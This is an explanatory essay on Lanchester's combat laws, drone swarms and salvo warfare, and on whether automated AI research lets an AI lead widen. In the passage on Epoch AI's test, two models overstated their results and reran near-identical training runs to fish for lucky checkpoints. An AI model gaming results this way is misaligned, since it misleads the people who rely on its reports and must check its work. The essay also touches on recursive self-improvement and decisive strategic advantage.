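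By the study's estimate, a J-20, a crewed Chinese stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as an autonomous aircraft roughly like the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. If the 300 fighters in the square-law battle cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones that beat them would cost as much as 202 J-20s, so the winning side would also have spent a third less. In the past, a side that relied on numbers to beat better aircraft usually had to spend more in total.

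For equal money, the second side could buy 1,410 drones, or 4.7 for each of the 300 fighters. To win, the fighters would have to be more than 22 times as lethal as the drones under the square law (4.7² is about 22), but only more than 4.7 times as lethal under the linear law. Whether mass is good value for money therefore depends much more on how the two forces engage each other than on the exact price of a drone.

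Chinese military writers have used the same equation. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026), a note for the US Army War College, summarises an article of 17 March 2026 in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces. The article cites the square law and argues that large swarms of cheap, networked drones could win by quantity, whereas earlier planners sought peak performance and let costs rise. It sets conditions similar to those Soviet tank planners faced: costs have to stay low, factories have to produce in volume, and the supply system has to keep delivering drones to the units that use them.

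The PLA Daily writers also think that drones can partly make up for weaknesses in morale and training, because machines don't tire or panic. But they want people to keep control of strategic judgement, planning and the response to surprises. McCauley thinks this dependence on human control could make the swarms less effective. He also thinks articles like this one could shift Chinese spending away from expensive aircraft and ships, although this one was written by theorists and isn't official policy.

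American researchers have a similar hope. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), also published by RAND, presents cheap, expendable drones as a way for the United States to offset a rival's larger forces. But if both countries follow this advice and buy swarms, they can't both outnumber each other, so the outcome will again depend on who can build more drones and whose are better.

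### What AI changes

By 1944 Germany had more new aircraft than it had trained pilots and fuel for. Autonomous aircraft would avoid the pilot shortage, and they would not need cockpits, ejection seats or life support. An air force could store them for years like missiles, with occasional tests, and would need no training aircraft.

In Ukraine, a person still flies or supervises most drones, while AI helps with navigation, recognising targets and the final approach, according to Kasapoglu's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Ukraine's separate drone branch has grown to about 20,000 soldiers, and Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, grew from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 by the spring of 2026. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that more drones currently require more people to load, repair, recover and reprogram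 them. Autonomy should cut the number of pilots long before the number of mechanics.

AI can also coordinate fire. Suppose 100 drones attack 100 targets, and every drone destroys whatever it aims at. If each drone picks its target at random, about 37 targets will escape because some drones will pick the same ones. If the drones divide up the targets, they will destroy all 100, nearly 60 per cent more with the same weapons. Human pilots try to do this by radio, but it gets harder as the numbers grow.

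Better software can improve every drone in a force at once, whereas in 1943 the Soviet Union had to fit a larger gun to each T-34 separately. Under the square law, doubling each unit's lethality is worth the same as having 41 per cent more units, because √2 is about 1.41. For a force of 950 drones, that would be like adding nearly 400.

Software updates help the better side too. In RAND's example, the 300 fighters would win if an update made them 12 per cent more lethal. The example uses only slightly more drones than the break-even number of 900, so a small change on either side reverses the result. The equal-money case, with 1,410 drones, is a stronger argument for mass because the fighters would need to become about two and a half times as lethal to win.

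America's lead in frontier models doesn't directly give it a lead in AI-guided weapons. Davis calculates that a small drone could carry an Nvidia H100 and a spare battery, but the power would last about ten seconds. Most drones instead send their data to a ground station for analysis or carry a much weaker chip. Russia's V2U, which seems designed to choose its own targets, uses a Chinese minicomputer and a small Nvidia module. A country with the best large models could use them to design and train small models for drones, but a rival could probably produce adequate ones without a frontier lab.

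AI may also help units hide, which would make the square law less applicable. Burdette and colleagues describe software that would coordinate decoys and fake radio traffic, and move troops when satellites can't see them. An enemy that can't pick out real targets has to fire blindly. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics* also describes an ambush version of Lanchester's equations, in which a small force of hidden defenders can do very well because they aim at attackers who can only fire into the general area.

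Decoys are valuable even under the square law because they absorb shots. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its total number of units squared, times their average lethality. So if the 300 fighters flew with 35 unarmed decoys that the drones couldn't tell from the fighters, their strength would rise from 810,000 to 904,500, just enough to win. Russia already sends decoys with its attack drones. In May 2026 it launched a record of more than 8,000 drones and decoys combined, about twice as many as in May 2025.

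### When one salvo decides the fight

Lanchester had in mind a steady stream of bullets and shells, each doing a little damage. Missiles arrive in bursts, and a defender can shoot some of them down. In 1995 Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, published a model for this kind of fighting. In each exchange:

ships lost = (missiles on target − missiles intercepted) ÷ hits needed to sink a ship

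Suppose ten expensive warships can each intercept eight missiles, and each takes two hits to sink. If forty cheap boats fire two missiles each, the warships intercept all 80. If fifty boats attack, they fire 100 missiles, and the twenty that get through sink all ten warships. A 25 per cent increase in boats raises the number of warships sunk from none to ten, which could never happen under Lanchester's equations.

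But the warships could win if they found the boats first. If each warship fired four missiles and every missile sank a boat, 40 of the 50 boats would sink before they could fire. The other ten could fire only 20 missiles, and the warships would intercept them all. Davis writes that Hughes set out to argue that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships, but found that many dispersed, weaker ships can destroy a superior fleet if they strike effectively first.

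Davis classes drones as salvos because they guide themselves or take guidance in flight, and a defender can intercept them. He estimates that one operator sending one drone at a time could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank got close enough to fire back. For the price of one Javelin, the main American shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, an army can buy more than 130 FPV drones, small aircraft that an operator steers through a video link. Even if only one in ten works, the army gets 13 hits. The calculation leaves out the operators' pay and the time lost to failed attacks, but the price difference is large enough to cover both.

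Much of the advantage of numbers in Ukraine comes from exhausting the defender. One of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones costs $20,000 to $30,000, according to Kasapoglu, while Western interceptors cost from $450,000 to about $3.7 million each. If Ukraine had fired one of the cheapest interceptors at each drone Russia launched in May 2026, it would have spent $3.6 billion that month, compared with at most about $240 million for Russia.

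Those ratios make defence look more hopeless than it is. An interceptor can be worth its price if it saves a power station, and defenders don't have to use expensive missiles. Ukrainian companies now build interceptor drones, some of which crash into their targets, for a fraction of what a missile costs, so defence becomes a contest of mass too.

Cheap weapons have been most successful at sea. By March 2022, Ukraine had almost no navy left. Its small explosive boats, with help from other weapons, have since destroyed or damaged about 30 per cent of the Russian naval force centred on the Black Sea Fleet. Autonomy contributed little to this success. Kasapoglu credits the boats' satellite links more than their hulls, because the links let people on shore steer and choose targets throughout the mission.

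Both sets of equations leave out a good argument for better weapons. *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, examines "virtual attrition", the effectiveness an enemy gives up to avoid a weapon it fears. Bombers that stay 500 miles away are less useful even if nobody shoots them down. But cheap weapons can have this effect too. Ukraine's boats forced Russian warships onto the defensive, which limited their ability to blockade trade.

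Seeing the other side first can matter more than numbers or quality. In Hedgehog 2025, a NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainian drone specialists faced several thousand attacking troops. In roughly half a day, the specialists notionally destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes. They combined their drones' images with other intelligence in one battle-management system, while the attackers moved as though they were partly hidden. Exercises can exaggerate results, but the attackers' vehicles were close together and easy to find, as they probably would have been in a real war.

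### Do real battles follow the equations?

The usual evidence for the square law is the 1945 battle in which American troops took Iwo Jima from Japan. A 2022 analysis, cited in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), found that the square law explained 99 per cent of the variation in American troop strength during the battle. But the linear law explained 90 per cent, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, explained 94 per cent. Because all three laws fit this well, the battle is weak evidence for any one of them. The basic laws failed to fit the battle of Kursk, even when it was divided into phases.

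MacKay thinks the poor fit is unsurprising. The square law describes a continuous mêlée in which everyone fights everyone, and people rarely keep accurate hourly records during that kind of fighting. Where good records exist, they usually describe many small engagements.

Researchers have also let the data choose the exponent. In this version, a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers to the power p, times its own numbers to the power q. Strength is then lethality times numbers to the power 1 + p − q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives an exponent of 2. MacKay reports a fit to a range of battles by the analyst Dean Hartley, with p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, which gives an exponent of only 0.7. The difference is enormous for a side facing weapons nine times as lethal as its own:

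| Exponent on numbers | Numerical advantage needed to offset 9:1 lethality |
|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 3 to 1 |
| 1 (linear law) | 9 to 1 |
| 0.7 (Hartley's fit) | 23 to 1 |

At RAND's price ratio, equal spending buys 4.7 drones for each fighter, which is enough only if the exponent is above about 1.4. MacKay warns that p and q vary widely between battles, so 0.7 is not a reliable basis for predicting the next one. It does show that assuming the square law is generous to the side with more weapons.

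Air combat records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and Korea don't follow Lanchester's square law, even though he intended his model to describe air combat. Massing aircraft gave no tactical advantage through concentrated fire. MacKay suggests one reason why the square law might not apply to a much better force. When a few excellent aircraft face a crowd, they find targets easily, while most of the crowd can't get into a position to shoot. The fight then follows something closer to the linear law, at least in its early stages.

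The best reply is that AI could make the square law more accurate. Pilots in a dogfight lose track of each other, so a large battle breaks up into duels, but drones that share what they see might keep fighting as one force. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of drones searching an area while losing members at random. A drone normally had to return to base before its findings counted. When drones could also pass data to neighbours, performance followed a qualitatively different pattern as the group grew. That is encouraging for networked swarms, but no two of them have yet fought a large battle.

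The basic equations also leave out reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) makes clear. They describe one battle between the forces present, whereas the Allies won by replacing their losses for years. On RAND's numbers, a side whose cheap drones lost every battle could not win the war by replacing them if both sides spent the same amount. In the linear-law battle, the winners lose about 106 fighters and the losers all 950 drones. Since one fighter costs as much as 4.7 drones, the losers have lost nearly twice as much money. They could keep that up only by spending about twice as much on replacements, as the richer Allies could.

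Lanchester's model is also weak because it treats α and β as fixed. In Ukraine a drone's effectiveness depends on the operator, the software, the terrain and the enemy's latest countermeasure, and Kasapoglu expects more complex models to replace it. RAND researchers who had studied the war found that artillery was the main means of delivering mass and regarded cheap drones as a possible complement. Kasapoglu's figures suggest that this has changed, since estimates for 2025 attribute 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides to drones.

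### Jamming, distance and supply

A remotely controlled drone is useless without its radio link, and jamming can cut the links of many drones at once. Because a swarm's strength depends on the square of its numbers, it loses proportionally more strength than drones. In RAND's example, the drones would lose if jamming stopped 51 of the 950. With 1,410 drones, the jammers would have to stop 36 per cent of them, which is a lot but not implausible if the drones all use the same frequencies.

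Onboard AI is the obvious answer to jamming. NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes how a Ukrainian operator flies a drone to the edge of the jammed area and then hands control to software, which locks onto the target's image in the drone's camera. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) also describes final guidance that works despite jamming. Some drones avoid radio by trailing a long fibre-optic cable. Davis reports that the two sides often adapt to each other's innovations in less than 12 weeks, so neither jamming nor any single way around it is likely to work for long. Drones that pick targets by themselves also have new weaknesses, since an enemy that learns what confuses their software can confuse every drone that runs it.

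Range is a harder problem for the numerous side. Clark and colleagues also simulated a swarm attacking a valuable target while a second swarm flew out to defend it. Each drone's chance of destroying an enemy depended on the distance between them. They varied the numbers, weapon ranges and rates of fire, and ran the battles repeatedly to see how many attackers survived. When the defenders' weapons fell below a critical range, they in effect faced a swarm 10 to 100 times larger. Drones that are destroyed before they can shoot only give the enemy more targets. The effect exceeds the 9:1 edge that Burdette and colleagues regard as a practical ceiling, but it comes from a simplified simulation, and Clark and colleagues say that tests on real drones are a separate question.

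The distance from base to battle has a similar effect. The Black Sea is only about 630 nautical miles across, and a Ukrainian explosive boat can reach Sevastopol from Odesa in under 12 hours. Guam, one of the main American bases in the western Pacific, is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan. If travel time means that only half of the drones can be over the battle at any time, the force has a quarter of its full strength under the square law.

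A larger force also needs more runways, fuel, spare parts and protected places to park. CSBA's *No Dominant Strategy* models how many sorties American uncrewed combat aircraft could fly from 25 possible sites, in 15 different arrangements, during a Chinese attempt to invade Taiwan in the early to mid-2030s. In the Pacific, cheap short-range weapons favour China and Taiwan, which would be fighting close to home. The United States would have to pay for range, which pushes it back towards fewer, more expensive aircraft.

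Ukrainian soldiers spread out, contrary to Lanchester's advice to concentrate. Their fighting positions are often 50 metres apart with two or three people in each, which amounts to fewer than 100 soldiers per mile of front. Germany held the western front in 1915 with about 3,500 per mile. According to Davis, troops who gather within reach of enemy drones will die, so they have to stay dispersed, come together briefly to take an objective, and scatter again. Drones can converge on a target even when their operators are many miles apart, so a commander can concentrate firepower without concentrating people, as long as the communication links and batteries last.

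### The price of leaving out the pilot

Mass is an advantage only if the units stay cheap, and American experience with uncrewed fighters is discouraging. The US Air Force wants Collaborative Combat Aircraft, autonomous jets that fly alongside crewed ones. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces them to an earlier programme that aimed for $3 million per aircraft. The air force secretary later estimated $25 million to $30 million for each of the new ones. Removing the pilot eliminates the cockpit, but a fighter still needs an engine, sensors and weapons, and the military tends to keep asking for better ones.

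The drone is still much cheaper than the newest crewed fighters. The same official expected one of those to cost $300 million, at least ten times as much as the drone. But the F-35 cost an average of $140 million when it entered service, only about five times as much as the drone, which is close to RAND's ratio of 4.7. If the drone's price doubled again, the price of one F-35 would buy between two and three drones. An F-35 that was nine times as lethal as a drone would then win, even under the square law.

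Small drones have stayed much closer to the wartime pattern of simple designs and long production runs. According to Davis, Ukraine, the world's 57th largest economy, can make four million a year. These drones lack the range and payload of a fighter, so they can replace some artillery and anti-tank missiles but are a much weaker substitute for aircraft.

Cheap weapons are also easier for the enemy to buy. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, found that drones had not given either side in Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because so much of the technology is commercial and each side quickly copied the other. In 1943, by contrast, Germany could not buy T-34 parts from the Soviet Union's suppliers. Scharre expects the United States to lose the kind of advantage it once had in stealth and precision weapons, because smaller states and armed groups can now buy accurate drones.

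In a war with China, the United States would be fighting the world's main drone supplier. China controls 80 to 90 per cent of the world drone market, Kasapoglu reports, and nearly all of Ukraine's drones contain Chinese materials or components, including motors, cameras and batteries. An American swarm could have better software but fewer drones than a Chinese one, because its cheapest parts are made in China.

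## Can a small lead in AI research grow by itself?

Unlike a drone, an AI model can do part of the work of designing a better model, and the better model can then do more of it. If this help is large enough, a developer with a slight lead will improve its models faster than its rivals do and pull further ahead, without hiring more people or buying more chips. The wartime lesson rests on the assumption that neither side can quickly use superior quality to produce still better quality, and that assumption would no longer hold.

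Automated AI R&D is the usual term for AI systems doing the research and engineering behind better AI systems. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on it for company researchers, forecasters and officials. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies were already using their best models to build the next ones. The workshop participants disagreed about how much this would speed up progress, and people still do.

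### How a lead can widen

Let A stand for the ability of a developer's AI systems. A simple model of the loop is:

dA/dt = kA^(1+s)

The left side is how fast ability grows. The constant k covers the other inputs to research, such as chips and people, and s measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement.

With s = 0, ability grows by the same percentage every month, like savings at a fixed interest rate. The leader is then always e^(kL) times as capable as a follower L months behind, which is the earlier formula for a capability lead written another way.

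With s = 1, AI that is twice as good also improves at twice the percentage rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take six, three and one and a half. However many doublings there are, they all fit into 24 months, so ability goes to infinity at a definite blow-up date, T. For any s above zero, the solution is A = (sk(T − t))^(−1/s). A follower L months behind is where the leader was at time t − L, which gives:

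leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = ((T − t + L) ÷ (T − t))^(1/s)

For a six-month lag and s = 1, the leader's systems are 1.25 times as capable as the follower's at 24 months before T, twice as capable at six months before, and seven times as capable at one month before. The loop widens this capability gap even though the follower still reaches every level exactly six months after the leader.

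No real system becomes infinitely able. The equation gives infinite ability at T because it keeps k fixed, which assumes that chips, electricity and time for experiments never run short as ability multiplies. In practice something would run short before T, and growth would slow. If both sides then reached the same limit, the follower would get there six months after the leader, and the gap in ability would close.

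The exponent can also be negative. This happens if each discovery makes the next one harder to find and better AI only partly makes up for the added difficulty. With s = −1, ability rises by the same amount every month, so a lead shrinks relative to the leader's ability. A follower who starts six months after the leader has half the leader's ability one year after the leader started, and 90 per cent of it after five years.

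### Where chips come in

Research also takes computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies in which the pace of progress rises with the square root of the compute they use for research, so four times the compute doubles the pace. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes the square root and does not estimate it from data. It is a reasonable guess, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments at once but often has to see the results of one before designing the next.

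Gan's model starts when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, better models make research ten times as fast for the same compute. This takes 18 months at full speed, a figure that Gan takes from a scenario by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project. The first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. On these numbers, a follower six months behind on the same path would be only 29 per cent of the way when the leader finished, and its AI would be making research about twice as fast, compared with ten times as fast for the leader.

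If A stands for research productivity, this is the s = 1 equation with k proportional to the square root of compute. Gan gives every company the same compute, but the equation also works for unequal rivals. Take a follower six months behind a leader that is 24 months from T, and keep each side's compute fixed. The ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's then develops like this:

| Months before the leader's T | Equal compute | Follower has 4 times the compute | Leader has 7 times the compute |
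|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2 | Follower has passed its own T | 3.9 |
| 1 | 7 | Follower has passed its own T | 21 |

With four times the leader's compute, the follower catches up after six months and reaches its own blow-up date nine months before the leader. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it reaches that date about 55 months after the leader, compared with six months when their compute is equal. So unequal compute, unlike the loop alone, can change the time lead.

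For s = 1, the time left before blow-up is 1 ÷ (kA), so the side with the larger ability² × compute reaches it first. This reverses Lanchester's square law, which squares numbers rather than quality.

A follower with a six-month lag has half the leader's ability six months before T, and needs more than four times the leader's compute to overtake. One month before T, it has a seventh of the leader's ability and needs more than 49 times the compute. A country that hopes to overtake by building more data centres therefore has to build them early. China currently has about a seventh of America's compute, so it would need AI about 2.6 times as able as America's just to be level in this race, and its models are somewhat behind.

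These results depend heavily on the exponents. If pace rose in direct proportion to compute, ability and compute would count equally. The ratio of seven also compares whole countries, but the developers within each country don't share their secrets or chips with each other. If three American companies split the country's compute equally, each would have 2.3 times as much as all of China. China's chips are also spread over dozens of developers.

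### Has research sped up?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, investigated this question inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

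METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on its main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4.

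Outsiders can't check the rest of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. Anthropic had been cautious in public before. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", but METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

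If one company's research pace doubled, its time lead would grow. In six months it would make as much progress as it used to make in a year, so a rival that started six months behind and didn't speed up would end up a year behind. Rivals with good models of their own would presumably speed up too, though perhaps by less.

The loop works only if AI is causing the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this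 year.

There is a simpler explanation that needs no loop. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, a recent comment compares developers' scores over time. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers for that. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025. If AI help had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, someone should now be moving at four times the original pace, and nobody is. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.)

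That reading fits the public scores well. But METR also saw internal figures on reinforcement learning, which could in principle show which explanation is right, and it still gave AI most of the credit. Anthropic's research has probably sped up, and AI has probably helped, but how much is still a guess.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the technology site Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The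 News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement usually means AI that builds its own successors unaided, but he seems to have meant AI that helps people build them.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. The October finding deserves more weight because, unlike the interview, it was supported by an index, though it covers an earlier period.

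### A sudden fall in loss

OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same passages from its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

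A change that sharp could mean that a loop is starting up, or it could have the more ordinary cause that *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) describes. In that account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the chips it had bought in the meantime. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten. OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of discoveries in training methods, with AI contributing, as early as 2027, which would put the loop's strongest effect in the future.

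Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

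Loss has broken its trend this year, but two broader capability indexes have not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning. A model that predicts text better may not gain proportionally more from thinking for longer. Until someone tests this hypothesis, a sevenfold change in loss is no reason to expect a sevenfold change in anything else.

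### Which parts of the job AI can do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September the company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact share. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of such data by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26 per cent was.

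AI can speed up a large share of a project's work and still make the whole project only modestly faster. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding eight times as fast. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/16 of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, no speed-up in coding can raise output beyond a fixed limit. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

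Surveys of researchers don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that Claude let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey from an earlier risk report and objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor record of judging their own speed-up.

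Controlled tests measure individual skills more clearly. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing good experiments is harder, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure this skill separately from coding. The benchmark has eight open-ended research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

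The best expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and cost about 30 times as much per run. Since December 2025, models' efficiency in using experimental compute has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. At the new rate, a six-month lead in models is worth as much as having four times as many chips for experiments, up from about 1.3 times as many at the old rate.

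However, Sherburn found no change in the trend when measuring the final score instead of the compute saved. Performance still doubled every 14.6 months. Both results can be right, because when scores rise slowly with extra compute, a slightly better researcher can save a lot of compute without getting a much higher score. For a country short of chips, saving compute may matter more than the higher score.

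Epoch AI tested something closer to invention. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to find a new way to train a model after pretraining. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither AI had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it trained more slowly, and with equal running time it achieved 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

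Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People had to check everything, which used up some of the time the AI was supposed to save. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned the human method from their training data and still could not match it, so the idea was hard to carry out as well as to think of.

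Anthropic reports a much better result on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Having a clear score to improve can't fully explain the better result, because Epoch AI's task had one too. The difference may be that Epoch's agents had to beat an already strong method, as frontier developers routinely must.

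### What could hold the loop back

The CSET workshop produced four scenarios for the automation of AI research. In the first, AI does an ever larger share of the work, its boost to research grows from 20 per cent to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and each bottleneck is overcome soon after it appears. In the second, AI takes over as much of the work, but the extra effort yields too little to keep progress accelerating. In the third, a few tasks resist automation and limit the speed of everything else. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so research moves quickly but still needs people.

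The case that a small lead can grow by itself rests largely on how fast AI's research effort can grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research non-profit Forethought, estimates that it grows 25-fold a year, because the number of chips for inference grows about 2.5-fold and each chip can run about ten times as many copies of a model of given ability. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If AI and people contributed equally at the start of a year, total effort would be about 13 times as large by the end.

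Those researchers would also need chips to run their experiments. On Forethought's figures, 13 times the research effort would share about 2.5 times the chips. Forethought accepts that progress would be slower in fields with expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development, and faster in those that can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as computer science. AI research is somewhere in between. Its experiments don't need patients, but a large training run takes months and ties up chips for that time. TasteVal suggests that better judgement can get more out of scarce chips, but the best model's advantage over a human expert there was 2.3 times, well short of 13.

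Improvements may already be getting harder to find, which would slow the loop. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. Under Gan's square-root rule, that alone should double the pace of research every year, if most of the money buys chips for research. Yet the company's capability scores rose at a fairly steady rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Either improvements were getting harder to find almost fast enough to offset the added chips, or extra chips help less than the square-root rule implies. In both cases, AI has to contribute a good deal to research just to keep progress steady, and more to speed it up.

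Anthropic thinks great ideas matter less than they seem to. In its view, breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that work. Anthropic also admits that the trend might stop for lack of chips, electricity or some judgement that training can't produce. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

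More data may not end this argument because, as Toner and colleagues noticed, both camps can explain away awkward evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a limit to the models' general intelligence, while others blamed clumsy software that somebody would soon improve. When AI takes over more tasks, optimists see the loop speeding up, and sceptics reply that the easy tasks are always automated first.

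Whether a country's lead grows depends on which bottleneck AI research hits first. If research is limited by chips for experiments, America's larger stock widens its lead. If it is limited by the judgement of a few people, the lead depends on where they live, which can change. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves, followers catch up, because they can take the easier path that the leader has already found.

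### Renting out the advantage

A developer that uses each model to help build the next may still not secure its lead. If it sells access to its third model, a rival can use that model to help build a fourth without having paid to develop the first two. The rival would then have the same AI help with its research as the leader, though it would still lack the leader's code, data and experience.

The obvious defence is to keep the best model inside the company and sell a weaker one. Developers already use new models for research before they release them. But holding back the best model loses revenue, and research competes with customers for the same chips. In Gan's model, the 18-month stretch lengthens to 22.1 months if a company cuts research from half of its compute to a quarter and gives the rest to customers. The extra four months are most of America's present lead over China, so a leader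 that gives most of its compute to customers could lose that lead to a rival that puts research first.

Limiting how much outsiders can buy is a compromise, because running thousands of AI researchers takes many chips. But even a small allowance is valuable, because research speed grows with the square root of compute. A rival that rented a tenth as much compute as the leader uses for research, and ran the same model, would move at nearly a third of the leader's pace.

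## Which leads last when two economies compete with AI?

A developer can use the money it earns from renting out its models to buy more chips, which can run more copies of the models and earn more money. A country might widen its lead this way even if AI did little to speed up research. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a 2026 report for RAND, Tobias Sytsma modeled two economies to work out when that would happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an AI lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The idea is related to decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to allow complete world domination, but a decisive economic advantage doesn't require military superiority or any wish to dominate.

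### Three gaps that feed each other

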